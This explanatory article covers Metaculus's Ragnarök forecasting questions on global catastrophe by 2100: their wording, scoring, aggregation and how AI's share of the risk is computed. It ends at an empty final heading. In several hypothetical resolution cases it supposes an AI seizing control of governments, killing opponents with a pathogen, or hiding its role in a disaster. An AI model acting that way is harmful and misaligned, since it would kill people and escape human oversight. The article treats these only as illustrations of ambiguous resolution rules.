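# The Metaculus Ragnarök questions on global catastrophe and the share of the risk they give to AI

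## What are the Ragnarök questions, and how does Metaculus produce a probability?

The Ragnarök questions are fourteen linked questions about global catastrophe on Metaculus, a website where members of the public put probabilities on future events. Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, opened the first in October 2018 and took the name from the end of the world in Norse myth. Forecasters estimate how likely the human population is to fall by at least 10 percent within any five-year period by 2100, what would cause such a fall, and whether the losses would reach 95 percent. Artificial intelligence is one of the listed causes, so the forecasts also give a probability of an AI catastrophe, which can be compared with the probabilities for nuclear war, engineered pathogens and other dangers.

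Metaculus began with the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, according to its *FAQ*. Any registered user can propose a question, and moderators choose which proposals to publish and edit their wording. Forecasters move a slider to the probability they believe, and they can change it as often as they like until the question closes. Unlike traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, they don't buy shares or stake money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists what draws them instead: accuracy leaderboards, tournaments with cash prizes or medals, and the wish to be right and to add to a public resource. Ragnarök is what Metaculus calls a question series, which has a leaderboard but no prize pool or medals.

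### Why Besiroglu wrote the series

Besiroglu, who posts on Metaculus as Tamay, wanted to sort the dangers by size. According to the series' results page on the site, the aim is to analyse some of the most likely catastrophes and identify potential causes of "our collective demise". *Ragnarök Question Series* (Tamay, 2018) introduced the project on 15 October 2018, four days after the first question opened. A year later, *Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019) reported the results so far, and by 10 February 2021 the table on that page drew on 1,820 predictions.

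In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Besiroglu argues for taking man-made risks seriously by contrasting the new risks from technology with the natural risks people have lived with throughout their evolutionary past, according to a machine-written abstract of the overall question's text. The wider literature on extinction expresses this contrast as a short calculation. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 percent chance of ending the species in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, about two in a billion. At one in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82 percent. The species' long survival is therefore evidence that the natural extinction risk is low. It offers little reassurance about nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945, or about engineered pathogens and advanced AI,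 for which the record is shorter still.

The calculation concerns extinction, which limits its use for this series. A species can lose a tenth of its members many times and recover, so the record constrains the risk of a 10 percent fall much more loosely. Also, only survivors can do the calculation, and philosophers disagree about how far that weakens it.

Besiroglu also pointed forecasters to two ways of reaching a number. They could estimate each kind of disaster directly or reason indirectly from very general facts. One indirect route is the Doomsday argument. If a person alive today is a random draw from all humans who will ever live, that person is unlikely to be among the very earliest, which suggests that future people will not enormously outnumber those born so far. Another route starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a vast and old universe shows no sign of other civilisations.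 One possible explanation is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they spread. Both arguments bear on how long humanity will last, but they don't indicate whether a virus or AI would be the cause of a catastrophe.

### The three layers

Tamay (2018) opened the series' overall question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, on 11 October 2018. It asks whether a global catastrophe will happen by 2100, meaning a fall in the human population of at least 10 percent within any period of five years or less.

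Each cause question assumes that such a catastrophe occurs and asks whether it will be due to one named cause. The first five opened in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), two days after the overall question. They cover AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, climate change or geoengineering, and nanotechnology. A question on natural pandemics did not open until November 2021, in the second year of COVID-19. A seventh covers "other risks".

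In the severity questions, forecasters assume that a catastrophe from a named cause has occurred and estimate the probability that it will reach near extinction, meaning that the population falls by at least 95 percent within 25 years. Besiroglu's series has one each for nuclear war, AI, biological catastrophe, climate disaster, nanotechnology and "other risk". Natural pandemics have a cause question but no severity question of their own.

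| Layer | Question | Opened | Forecasters | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 11 October 2018 | 398 | August 2025 |
| Cause | AI | 13 October 2018 | 468 | June 2026 |
| Cause | Nuclear war | 13 October 2018 | 272 | 2025 |
| Cause | Climate change or geoengineering | 13 October 2018 | 279 | August 2025 |
| Cause | Biotechnology | 13 October 2018 | 220 | early 2025 |
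| Cause | Nanotechnology | 13 October 2018 | 183 | November 2025 |
| Cause | Natural pandemics | 24 November 2021 | 77 | October 2025 |
| Cause | Other risks | – | 30 | late 2024 |
| Severity | Nuclear war | 22 November 2018 | 196 | November 2025 |
| Severity | AI | 13 January 2019 | 309 | November 2025 |
| Severity | Biological catastrophe | 13 January 2019 | 161 | November 2025 |
| Severity | Climate disaster | – | 188 | late 2024 |
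| Severity | Nanotechnology | – | 83 | November 2025 |
| Severity | Other risk | 29 December 2021 | 30 | January 2025 |

A dash means no confirmed date. The series was still live in July 2026, when Metaculus listed it with 14 questions, the same number as in the table.

The AI cause question attracts the most forecasters. Metaculus showed 468 in June 2026, up from 434 the previous November. Forecasters choose which questions to answer, and many answer the earlier questions in the chain but not the later ones. In November 2025 the AI severity question had only 309 forecasters, so at least 125 people had judged whether AI would be the cause without judging how bad the result would be. At least 100 of the 183 forecasters on the nanotechnology cause question had also skipped the severity question. Combining the answers therefore mixes the views of partly different groups.

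### What a conditional question asks

Every question below the top layer is conditional: it asks how likely one event is on the supposition that another has happened. In symbols, the probability of B given A is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

For a cause question, A is a global catastrophe and B is that the named cause brought it about. The answer doesn't measure how likely A is. A forecaster who thinks a global catastrophe is almost impossible should still give a high answer for AI if they think AI would be the most likely cause of one. It is therefore a mistake to read the answer to the AI cause question, the AI share, as the probability of an AI catastrophe.

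Metaculus (2023) introduced the conditional pair, a special format for such questions, more than four years after Besiroglu's series began. A conditional pair links two existing questions, a parent and a child, and forecasters estimate the child's probability both if the parent resolves yes and if it resolves no. In the example in Metaculus' *Introducing conditional pairs*, the parent is whether the search engine Bing would reach a 5 percent market share by March 2024, and the child is whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the child a 56 percent probability if Bing reached that share and 44 percent if it did not. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition was not met, so it does not affect anyone's score, and scores the other like an ordinary question.

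The Ragnarök questions don't have this mechanism. Each is a yes-or-no question with the condition written into its wording, and its text has to specify what happens to the forecasts if no catastrophe occurs.

### How forecasters earn a score

A forecaster's score depends on the probability they gave to what happened. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of that probability. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that this rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating exactly what they believe.

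The Baseline score rescales the logarithmic score to compare a forecast with a coin toss. For a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the true outcome. A forecast of 50 percent scores zero whatever happens. Suppose someone believes an event is 80 percent likely. Exaggerating that probability lowers their expected score. Stating 80 percent gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not, an expected gain of 28. Stating 90 percent gains 85 or loses 232, an expected gain of 21. At 99 percent the possible loss is 564 points, and the expected result drops to minus 34.

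Metaculus also computes a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between one person's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. Peer scores on a question sum to zero, so a forecaster gains only by beating the others. Both scores are averaged over the period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, which for the Ragnarök questions is the end of the century. On yes-or-no questions, the site accepts only forecasts from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, so a user who puts the chance of near extinction from some cause at one in a million cannot enter that figure.

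### From many forecasts to one number

The probability on a question's page is the community prediction, a weighted median in which recent forecasts count for more. Metaculus uses only each person's latest forecast and leaves out bots by default. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. The weighted median is the value with half the total weight on either side. Outliers have little effect on a median. If it is 40 percent, raising one forecast from 90 percent to 99 percent does not change it.

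The weights rise steeply toward the newest forecasts. The AI cause question has 468 forecasters, and if all their forecasts are standing, the newest 28 or so carry half the total weight. On a question with 30 forecasts, the newest six do. A large number of forecasters is therefore weaker evidence of broad opinion behind the current figure than it seems. Metaculus chose this design so that the figure responds when many people change their minds but doesn't jump at every new entry. On a question with N forecasters, it takes roughly √N new or updated forecasts to move the figure substantially, or about 22 on the AI cause question.

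Old forecasts can also drop out of the community prediction altogether. Metaculus gives an example with three people on a five-day question. Alex says 80 percent throughout, Bailey says 60 percent and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20 percent. The community prediction starts at 70 percent, falls to 60 when Cedar joins, and falls to 50 when Bailey leaves, although nobody has changed a forecast. By default, the site now withdraws a forecast once a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. This removes old forecasts quickly from a question that runs for a few months, but on one that runs from 2018 to 2100, a forecast can stay for about eight years without an update.

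Metaculus takes the median of each question separately, so the community predictions for related questions can be inconsistent. They need not add up to 100 percent, even when only one of the outcomes can occur. A multiple-choice question would require that total, but Besiroglu's questions about causes are posted separately.

For years Metaculus also computed a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to users with better records and corrected the result for calibration, meaning any mismatch between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Metaculus says part of this correction was "extremising", or pushing the pooled figure away from 50 percent to offset systematic biases in human judgement. A common way to do this, though not necessarily the one Metaculus used, is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, a pooled forecast of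 20 percent, or odds of one to four, becomes odds of one to eight, about 11 percent. The usual justification is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore cautious, so simply pooling their forecasts gives a more cautious figure than the combined evidence warrants.

Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and users can now see its record only in the Aggregation Explorer, a tool on the site for viewing other ways of pooling forecasts. It had been only slightly more accurate than the community prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent earns 0.25. The questions behind those scores had all resolved within a few years of opening, however. On the Ragnarök questions the two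 predictions were much further apart, and no outcome can yet show which was more accurate.

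## What would have to happen for each question to resolve yes?

The overall question resolves yes if the human population "(on Earth, and possibly elsewhere)" falls by at least 10 percent in any period of five years or less. With about 8.3 billion people alive today, that is a fall of about 830 million. The threshold grows with the population, and would exceed a billion at the peak of about 10.3 billion that the United Nations projects for the 2080s. People who moved to another planet would still count, so emigration could not resolve the question yes.

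The deadline is the end of 2099. Tamay wrote "by 2100" in the title, and forecasting ends on 1 January 2100. Metaculus used to define "by" a date as before that date begins, though it now tells question writers to use "before" because it is clearer. A fall that reached 10 percent in the summer of 2100 would therefore be too late.

### Ten percent in five years

No disaster since 1900 has come near this threshold. In the Metaculus essay *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Tamay used estimates from *The Economist* to put the threshold at no less than 40 times the death toll of COVID-19, which implies that about 20 million people had died of the disease. More people have died of it since, so the multiple would be somewhat lower now.

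The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people by a common estimate, just under 3 percent of the 1.8 billion then alive. Estimates range from 17 million to 100 million, and even the highest is less than 6 percent of the population. The Second World War killed 70 to 85 million people in six years, between 3 and 4 percent. The Black Death came closest, killing between a third and a half of Europeans, most of them from 1347 to 1351. That was perhaps 25 to 40 million of some 400 million people worldwide, or 6 to 10 percent, not counting the heavy losses in the Middle East and North Africa. Medieval population figures are too rough to show whether the plague would have resolved the question yes.

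The five-year window excludes losses of the same size that happen more slowly. After 1492, disease, war and enslavement killed perhaps 50 million Indigenous Americans, about a tenth of humanity, but over roughly a century.

The question also depends on the net change in population, so births can offset deaths. Births now exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. A disaster that killed 830 million people in a month would reduce the population by a tenth, and the question would resolve yes even if later births made up the loss. If the same number of extra deaths were spread evenly over five years and births continued at today's rate, normal growth would offset about 350 million of them, and the population would fall by less than 6 percent. A disaster that slow would have to kill nearly 1.2 billion people to reduce the population by a tenth. The world probably had more people in 1945 than in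 1939, despite the Second World War.

A companion Metaculus question, about when an AI catastrophe will happen if one does, describes a catastrophe as one that "claims" at least 10 percent of the population, which seems to refer to deaths. The two definitions agree for a sudden disaster but can differ for a slow one.

A decline in births alone would hardly ever shrink the population fast enough. To lose 10 percent in five years, a population has to shrink by about 2.1 percent a year. About 0.8 percent of the world's people die each year, so even if all births stopped now, the population would fall by only about 4 percent in five years. If women everywhere averaged one child each, every generation would be about half the size of the one before, and the population would eventually shrink by a little over 2 percent a year, which could be fast enough. But the age structure would take most of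 a lifetime to adjust, and the world average is still above two children. The United Nations projects that the population will fall by only about 1 percent between its peak and 2100.

### Ninety-five percent in 25 years

*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Besiroglu's Effective Altruism Forum summary of the results, defines near extinction as a fall in population of at least 10 percent within five years and at least 95 percent within 25 years. Any fall that meets the second condition also meets the first. If the population kept at least 55 percent of its members in each of the five five-year periods, at least 0.55^5, or just over 5 percent, would remain after 25 years. A 95 percent fall therefore requires a drop of more than 45 percent in at least one of those periods.

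Near extinction in this sense could still leave about 415 million people alive, which is 5 percent of today's population and roughly as many as lived in the fifteenth century. A severity question would resolve yes if a disaster killed 95 percent of humanity, even if the survivors kept farms, cities and governments, but it would resolve no if the disaster killed 94 percent.

The only suggested precedent for a catastrophe this severe is the Toba eruption in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which Tamay's essay names as a possible case. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists it as a 97 percent drop in population, possibly due to a supervolcano. Archaeologists have since found communities in southern Africa and India that seem to have come through the eruption with little disruption, so the size of the drop and the volcano's part in it are in doubt.

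The speed of the decline matters here too. If an engineered virus made everyone infertile, humanity would eventually die out, but most of the people alive at the start would still be living 25 years later. The population would pass the two thresholds only decades after the infection, as the last generation grew old.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

The AI cause question resolves yes only if there is a global catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". An AI takeover is not enough by itself. If AI systems permanently seized control of every government but nobody died, the overall question would stay unresolved.

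Tamay's title for the question is narrower than this rule. It refers to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode", which suggests a system that malfunctions or pursues the wrong goal. The rule's term "deployment" also covers a system that works as its owner intends, such as a fleet of autonomous weapons that obeys an order to exterminate a population. However, an AI that escaped from a developer's computers during testing would be a clear failure, but its developer might never have deployed it.

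Metaculus has had trouble with this kind of gap before, in a question on whether Russia would order a "general mobilization" by January 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, the criteria defined the phrase differently from its usual meaning, and the administrators resolved the question as neither yes nor no.

"Principally" is harder to apply than "deployment", because large disasters have several causes and the word sets no minimum for AI's share of the cause. Four cases illustrate the problem.

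Suppose first that a terrorist designs a virus with help from an AI model, and the virus kills a billion people. The biotechnology cause question, which Tamay worded as "due to biotechnology or bioengineered organisms", clearly covers this, but the AI question might not. Even if the terrorist could not have made the virus without the model, the laboratory equipment and the terrorist's wish to kill were also necessary, and "principally" seems to mean more than "necessary". A model that answered a few technical questions would not be the principal cause. The case for a yes is much stronger if the model did nearly all the scientific work for someone with no training. Forecasters have to decide for themselves how much help, between these two extremes, would make the model the main cause.

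A nuclear war that began with a false alarm from an AI warning system would count as nuclear war, since Tamay asked only whether the catastrophe would be "due to nuclear war", whatever started it. It would also literally be an AI failure. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system, which did not use AI in the modern sense, wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. If the Soviet leadership had launched its missiles in response, historians would have called the result a nuclear war, and few would have called it a computing disaster. Describing such a war this way makes a no on the AI question easier to defend. A yes would be easier to defend if the AI had fired the missiles itself, with no person able to stop it.

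If an AI took over the world and used a pathogen to kill its opponents, the AI question should resolve yes, because the AI chose the goal and the method. Yet the deaths would also be "due to" a bioengineered organism, and the biotechnology question's title doesn't exclude organisms made by machines. A terrorist could release an identical virus. The two cases would then differ only in who decided to release it, and the survivors might not know who that was.

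A war fought over AI is the least likely of the four to count. Suppose one country bombs another's data centres to stop it from building a superintelligent system, and the conflict spreads. The two sides are fighting about AI, but no AI system has to do any of the killing, and if the attack came early enough, the feared system was never deployed. If the war turned nuclear, it would belong under nuclear war. Otherwise it could only go under "other risks", because the series has no cause question for conventional war.

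A conventional war would be unlikely to reach the threshold. One member of Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong tournament record, used ten million deaths as the threshold for a world war when the group estimated the chance of a third one. The Ragnarök threshold is about 80 times higher.

Famine would raise similar problems. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 17 events that meet its strict definition of a catastrophe, of which eight are famines, five are wars and four are epidemics. Besiroglu's series has no cause question for famine, so the deaths would have to be counted under whatever caused the famine. Starvation after a nuclear exchange would fall under nuclear war. If an AI shut down power grids and ports, the resulting famine would be an AI catastrophe on a natural reading, though most of the victims would have died of hunger months later.

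Anything that fits none of the named causes belongs under "other risks", a cause question that Tamay opened in December 2021. Such leftover categories are hard to judge. Samotsvety tried to list every plausible danger and still rated unlisted dangers among the most likely sources of catastrophe. This worried one of its forecasters, who argued that probabilistic reasoning breaks down "when your categories are imperfect".

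These ambiguities already affect the forecasts. Two forecasters might agree on every detail of the future and think the most likely catastrophe is a virus engineered with AI help. If one counts this as an AI catastrophe and the other counts it only as biotechnology, they could enter 60 and 20 percent on the AI cause question. In the community prediction, this would look like a disagreement about AI, although they differ only on how to classify the virus. The wide reading will also cover more catastrophes over time, because by the second half of the century AI will probably have some part in almost every weapon, laboratory and warning system. Since one disaster can fit two questions, the answers to the cause questions can add up to more than 100 percent.

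Metaculus could clarify the AI cause question, but that question has been open for eight years. Under Metaculus's rules, clarifications are most appropriate when a question has not been open for long, because a change in meaning can hurt people who have already forecast.

### If there is no catastrophe, or more than one

If the century ends without a global catastrophe, the overall question resolves no and forecasters receive their scores. The cause and severity questions would then have no answer, so Metaculus would annul them without scoring them, as it does with the half of a conditional pair whose condition is not met. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023. Before that, it labeled every question it could not settle "ambiguous", which also left the question unscored. The companion question on the date of an AI catastrophe still has the older label in its terms.

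A severity question can lapse even when a catastrophe occurs. Suppose a nuclear war in 2050 kills 15 percent of humanity, the population then recovers, and nothing comparable happens before 2100. The overall question and the nuclear cause question resolve yes, and the nuclear severity question resolves no. The AI cause question also resolves no, and forecasts on the AI severity question go unscored because there was no AI catastrophe.

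A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out that the questions seem to cover any catastrophe by 2100, not just the first. In the comment's example, a nuclear conflict strikes in 2030 and a bioengineered disease in 2060. On that reading, both cause questions resolve yes, while the overall question resolves yes only once. The AI cause question would also have to stay open until 2100 after the 2030 war, in case an AI catastrophe came later.

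The titles could also be read the opposite way. They have the form "If a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to" a given cause, and "it" suggests a single event. If only the first catastrophe counted, the AI and biotechnology questions would resolve no in 2030 because of the war. The commenter's reading fits the series better, because the overall question covers the whole period to 2100 and no title mentions a first catastrophe. Tamay's essay does treat the causes of near extinction as mutually exclusive, but only to simplify a calculation.

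Two disasters could also cross the threshold together even if neither would alone. If a war killed 6 percent of humanity and an unrelated pandemic killed 5 percent of the survivors a year later, the population would be down by 10.7 percent, leaving births and other deaths aside. The overall question would resolve yes. An administrator could name the larger disaster as the cause, choose "other risks", or decide that the cause questions did not provide for the situation and annul them.

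Even a single disaster might leave too little evidence to resolve a question. Metaculus asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022, and resolved the question as ambiguous because no clear evidence established the number, though more than 100 probably did. The origin of a pandemic that had killed a tenth of humanity could be harder to establish, particularly if an AI had reason to hide its role.

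### Dates that leave too little time

A catastrophe counts as a near extinction if the population falls by 95 percent within 25 years, so one that began in December 2099 could still qualify in December 2124. Tamay scheduled the "other risk" severity question to resolve at the end of that month, exactly 25 years after forecasting closes. The AI severity question closes on the same day in 2099, but Tamay scheduled it to resolve in June 2101, less than 18 months later. The nuclear severity question has two weeks less between closing and resolution than the AI question.

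Metaculus also has a severity question for natural pandemics, apparently in addition to the fourteen questions it lists. The question opened in April 2024 under the title of Tamay's series, has only 18 forecasters, and is scheduled to resolve one day after it closes.

| Severity question | Scheduled resolution | Latest start that leaves a full 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | 1 January 2100 | 1 January 2075 |
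| Nuclear war | 31 May 2101 | 31 May 2076 |
| AI | 15 June 2101 | 15 June 2076 |
| Other risk | 31 December 2124 | 31 December 2099 |

If the dates were binding, the AI question would allow less time than the "other risk" question for a catastrophe in the last quarter of the century to become a near extinction. Suppose an AI disaster in 2095 kills half of humanity, and the collapse of farming and medicine brings the loss to 95 percent by 2115. The population would still be well above the threshold in June 2101, so an administrator who kept to the schedule would resolve the AI question no, although the same deaths from an "other risk" would resolve that question yes.

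The scheduled resolution dates probably aren't binding. Metaculus describes a question's resolution date as "often just a guess" and resolves questions once events have met the criteria or conclusively failed to meet them, so the AI severity question in the example should stay open past June 2101 and resolve yes in 2115. A forecaster who took the displayed date literally would still have reason to lower their estimate a little, mainly for disasters that kill slowly. An AI that killed nearly everyone within weeks would meet the rule under either date. Most forecasters also expect an AI catastrophe, if there is one, to come early. In 2025 the median date on the companion question was in the mid-2030s, more than 60 years before the scheduled resolution.

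## How do the linked questions combine into a probability of AI catastrophe?

None of the fourteen questions asks directly how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2100. To get that probability, one has to multiply the answer to the overall question by the AI share:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(global catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | global catastrophe)

The chain rule, a rearrangement of the definition of conditional probability, gives the probability of an AI catastrophe as the probability of a global catastrophe multiplied by the AI share. If the overall answer is 20 percent, 200 of 1,000 equally likely futures contain a global catastrophe. If the AI share is 30 percent, AI is the cause in 60 of those 200, so the implied risk is 60 in 1,000, or 6 percent. The other 800 futures contain no AI catastrophe, because in this series an AI catastrophe is by definition a global one.

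Near extinction needs one more factor, the answer to the AI severity question:

P(near extinction from AI) = P(global catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | global catastrophe) × P(near extinction | AI catastrophe)

If that answer is 50 percent, 30 of the 60 AI catastrophes reach near extinction, and the implied risk is 3 percent.

Multiplying the answers gives the wrong result when forecasters overlook that the AI cause question assumes a catastrophe has happened. Someone who gives a global catastrophe a 25 percent probability and an AI catastrophe 5 percent should enter 20 percent on that question, since 5 is a fifth of 25. If they enter 5 percent instead, the calculation counts the chance of no catastrophe twice, and their implied risk drops to 1.25 percent. The pooled answers don't show how many people make this mistake.

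### The table of February 2021

*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists five implied risks of catastrophe by 2100. According to Metaculus' results page, each is the answer to the overall question multiplied by the answer to one cause question. The table contains only the products, but readers can work out the likely inputs.

| Cause | Implied risk in the table | Reconstructed share |
|---|---|---|
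| Nuclear war | 4.18% | 22% |
| Biotechnology | 4.18% | 22% |
| AI | 3.99% | 21% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71% | 9% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.57% | 3% |
| Sum | 14.63% | 77% |

If Besiroglu multiplied whole percentages, the overall answer must have been 19 percent. Each risk, in hundredths of a percentage point, equals the overall answer times a share, both in percent. The risks are 418, 418, 399, 171 and 57, and the only whole numbers that divide all of them are 1 and 19. An overall answer of 1 percent would require shares above 100 percent. For AI, 19 percent times a share of 21 percent is 3.99 percent.

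The fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. Four unrelated whole numbers share a common factor of ten or more in fewer than one in 2,500 cases. While this table was current, a Metaculus employee also told a reader that the Metaculus Prediction on the overall question was above 14 percent but below the community prediction, then 24 percent. Besiroglu used forecasts weighted by track record, so a figure of 19 percent is consistent with the employee's account.

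AI's probability is only 0.19 percentage points below those of the other two top causes, nuclear war and biotechnology, because its share of the risk is 21 percent and theirs are 22 percent each. The second decimal place comes from the multiplication, and none of the forecasts was that precise. The overall probability scales every cause's figure equally, so if it had been 10 percent, the AI figure would have been 2.1 percent and the ranking would have stayed the same.

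### Adding up the causes

Besiroglu also gave a total of 13.85 percent, assuming that the five catastrophes are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely. Under that assumption, the probability of avoiding all five is the product of the probabilities of avoiding each, and the total is whatever remains:

1 − (0.9582 × 0.9582 × 0.9601 × 0.9829 × 0.9943) = 0.1385

In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Besiroglu called independence "likely to be an inappropriate assumption", since some catastrophes could make others worse. If the five individual risks stayed the same, such links would lower the total, because more catastrophes would occur together, leaving fewer futures with any. In the extreme case, the less likely catastrophes would occur only in futures that also had the most likely one, and the total would be 4.18 percent. Besiroglu nevertheless described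 13.85 percent as a minimum, because the list omits some dangers.

The assumption of independence also conflicts with the wording of the cause questions, which ask what "such a catastrophe" will be due to. If each catastrophic future has one cause, each cause accounts for a separate part of the probability of catastrophe. Learning that the catastrophe was a nuclear war would then reduce the probability that it was an AI catastrophe to zero, whereas under independence that probability would stay at 3.99 percent. Adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive causes gives 14.63 percent. The independence formula gives 0.78 percentage points less because it allows for futures in which two or more of the causes occur.

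That correction is small, but neither total is the best estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe, because the overall question covers that risk directly. Its reconstructed answer was 19 percent. The five causes account for 14.63 points of that, which leaves about 4.4 points assigned to no cause. The unassigned part is larger if the questions cover every catastrophe up to 2100 and some futures contain more than one. With independent causes, it would be about 5.2 points, and the unlisted dangers would need a combined probability of about 6 percent to bring the total to 19 percent.

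Some of the gap must belong to dangers that had no cause question in February 2021, such as natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroids.

Some of the 4.4 points may also come from the way Metaculus calculated its figures, because it adjusted each question separately. Suppose four exclusive causes each have a 25 percent share. Extremising each answer with a power of 1.5, as in the earlier illustration, turns 25 percent into about 16 percent. The four shares then total only about 65 percent, even though no forecaster believed in a fifth cause. Metaculus never published its exact formula, so it is unknown how much of the 4.4 points forecasters meant for unlisted dangers.

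### Multiplying pooled answers

For one person with consistent beliefs, the chain rule is exact. Metaculus, however, pools the answers to each question before anyone multiplies them, and the result can differ from what one would get by multiplying each person's answers first and then pooling the products. Take three forecasters who give the same answer to both questions:

| | Overall answer | AI share | Own implied risk |
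|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Second forecaster | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Third forecaster | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 24.7% |

Their implied risks average 24.7 percent, but multiplying the two average answers gives only 16 percent. The difference of 8.7 points is the covariance, a measure of how far the two sets of answers rise and fall together. If the same three people had paired their answers as 10 and 80, 30 and 30, and 80 and 10, their implied risks would be 8, 9 and 8 percent. The average would then be 8.3 percent, although each question would have the same three answers. Someone who sees only the two published distributions can't tell these cases apart.

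On the Ragnarök questions, forecasters who give a higher overall probability of catastrophe probably also tend to give AI a larger share of it, because fear of AI raises both answers. Suppose three people agree that all dangers other than AI add up to 10 percent, but put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1, 10 and 50 percent. If the causes are mutually exclusive, their overall answers are 11, 20 and 60 percent, and their AI shares are about 9, 50 and 83 percent. Their average AI risk is 20.3 percent, but multiplying their average overall answer by their average AI share gives 14.4 percent. Forecasters who mainly fear nuclear war weaken this correlation, since they give a high overall answer and a low AI share.

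This is an example of a general result about averaging probabilities, which *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) credits to Dalkey (1975). Updating each person's probabilities on a piece of evidence and then averaging them usually gives a different result from averaging first and then updating. Each forecaster's AI share is their view after supposing that a catastrophe has occurred. In the table, the third forecaster thought a catastrophe eight times as likely as the first did, so its occurrence would be evidence that the third understood the world better. Weighting each AI share by that forecaster's overall answer raises the average share from 40 percent to 61.7 percent. Multiplying that by the average overall answer of 40 percent gives the correct figure of 24.7 percent.

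The two methods agree if everyone gives the condition the same probability. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) includes this weaker requirement, which it calls moderate commutativity, in a mathematical characterisation of averaging. If all three forecasters had put the overall risk at 40 percent and kept their AI shares of 10, 30 and 80 percent, their implied risks would be 4, 12 and 32 percent, and both methods would give an average of 16 percent. Actual forecasters disagree widely about the overall risk, with the middle half of the answers to Tamay's overall question ranging from 10 to 60 percent in August 2025.

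The community prediction is a median, not an average. In the table, the median answer to each question is 30 percent, and the product of the medians, 9 percent, is also the median of the three implied risks. The two always match when the forecasters rank in the same order on both questions, because the same person then gives both median answers. When the order differs, the product can be too high or too low. Suppose three people answer 10, 50 and 90 percent to the overall question and 50, 10 and 90 percent, respectively, to the AI question. The medians multiply to 25 percent, but the implied risks are 5, 5 and 81 percent, with a median of 5. If their overall answers are 90, 20 and 20 percent and their AI shares are 20, 90 and 20 percent, the medians multiply to 4 percent, but the median implied risk is 18 percent. On Metaculus, the people who give the median answers may not even have answered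 both questions.

No rule for pooling probabilities removes every inconsistency. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), a paper on estimating flows of materials, compares two common rules. With averaging, the pooled probability that either of two exclusive events happens equals the sum of their pooled probabilities, but the result can depend on whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. Geometric pooling multiplies people's probabilities for each possibility, takes the appropriate root and rescales the results to total 100 percent. It gives the same result whether the update comes before or after pooling, but the pooled probability of either event can differ from the sum. O'Hagan and colleagues, whom the paper cites, point out that no formula can have both properties.

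For the three forecasters in the table, geometric pooling over three possibilities (an AI catastrophe, another catastrophe and none) gives an overall answer of 31.2 percent and an AI share of 36.5 percent. Their product, 11.4 percent, is exactly the pooled probability of an AI catastrophe. But pooling only the yes-or-no answers to the overall question by the same rule gives 36.5 percent instead of 31.2. Besiroglu's table multiplies from one layer to the next and adds across causes, so it needs pooled figures that stay consistent under both operations, and medians guarantee neither kind of consistency. For example, if three people each give 80 percent to a different cause and 10 percent to each of the other two, every cause has a median of 10 percent, and the shares total only 30 percent.

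Some statisticians think these inconsistencies matter little. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports an argument from Lindley and from Genest and Zidek that a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief, so it needn't behave like one. That is a reasonable defence of using the median to summarise a single question. It is a weaker defence of multiplying two medians and calling the result the community's probability of an AI catastrophe, because that calculation treats the pooled answers as one person's beliefs.

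Even if we had everyone's individual answers, we would still have to choose between the average and the median of the implied risks. In the table, the third forecaster alone contributes more than 21 of the 24.7 points in the average. Bates objects to averages for this reason in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, arguing that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain across several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to report that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. That describes the typical case well, but someone who thinks each of the three forecasters is equally likely to be right, and has to decide how much to spend on prevention, should use 24.7 percent. A one-in-three chance that the risk is 64 percent is a good reason to act, even if the middle estimate is 9 percent.

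### The most recent answers

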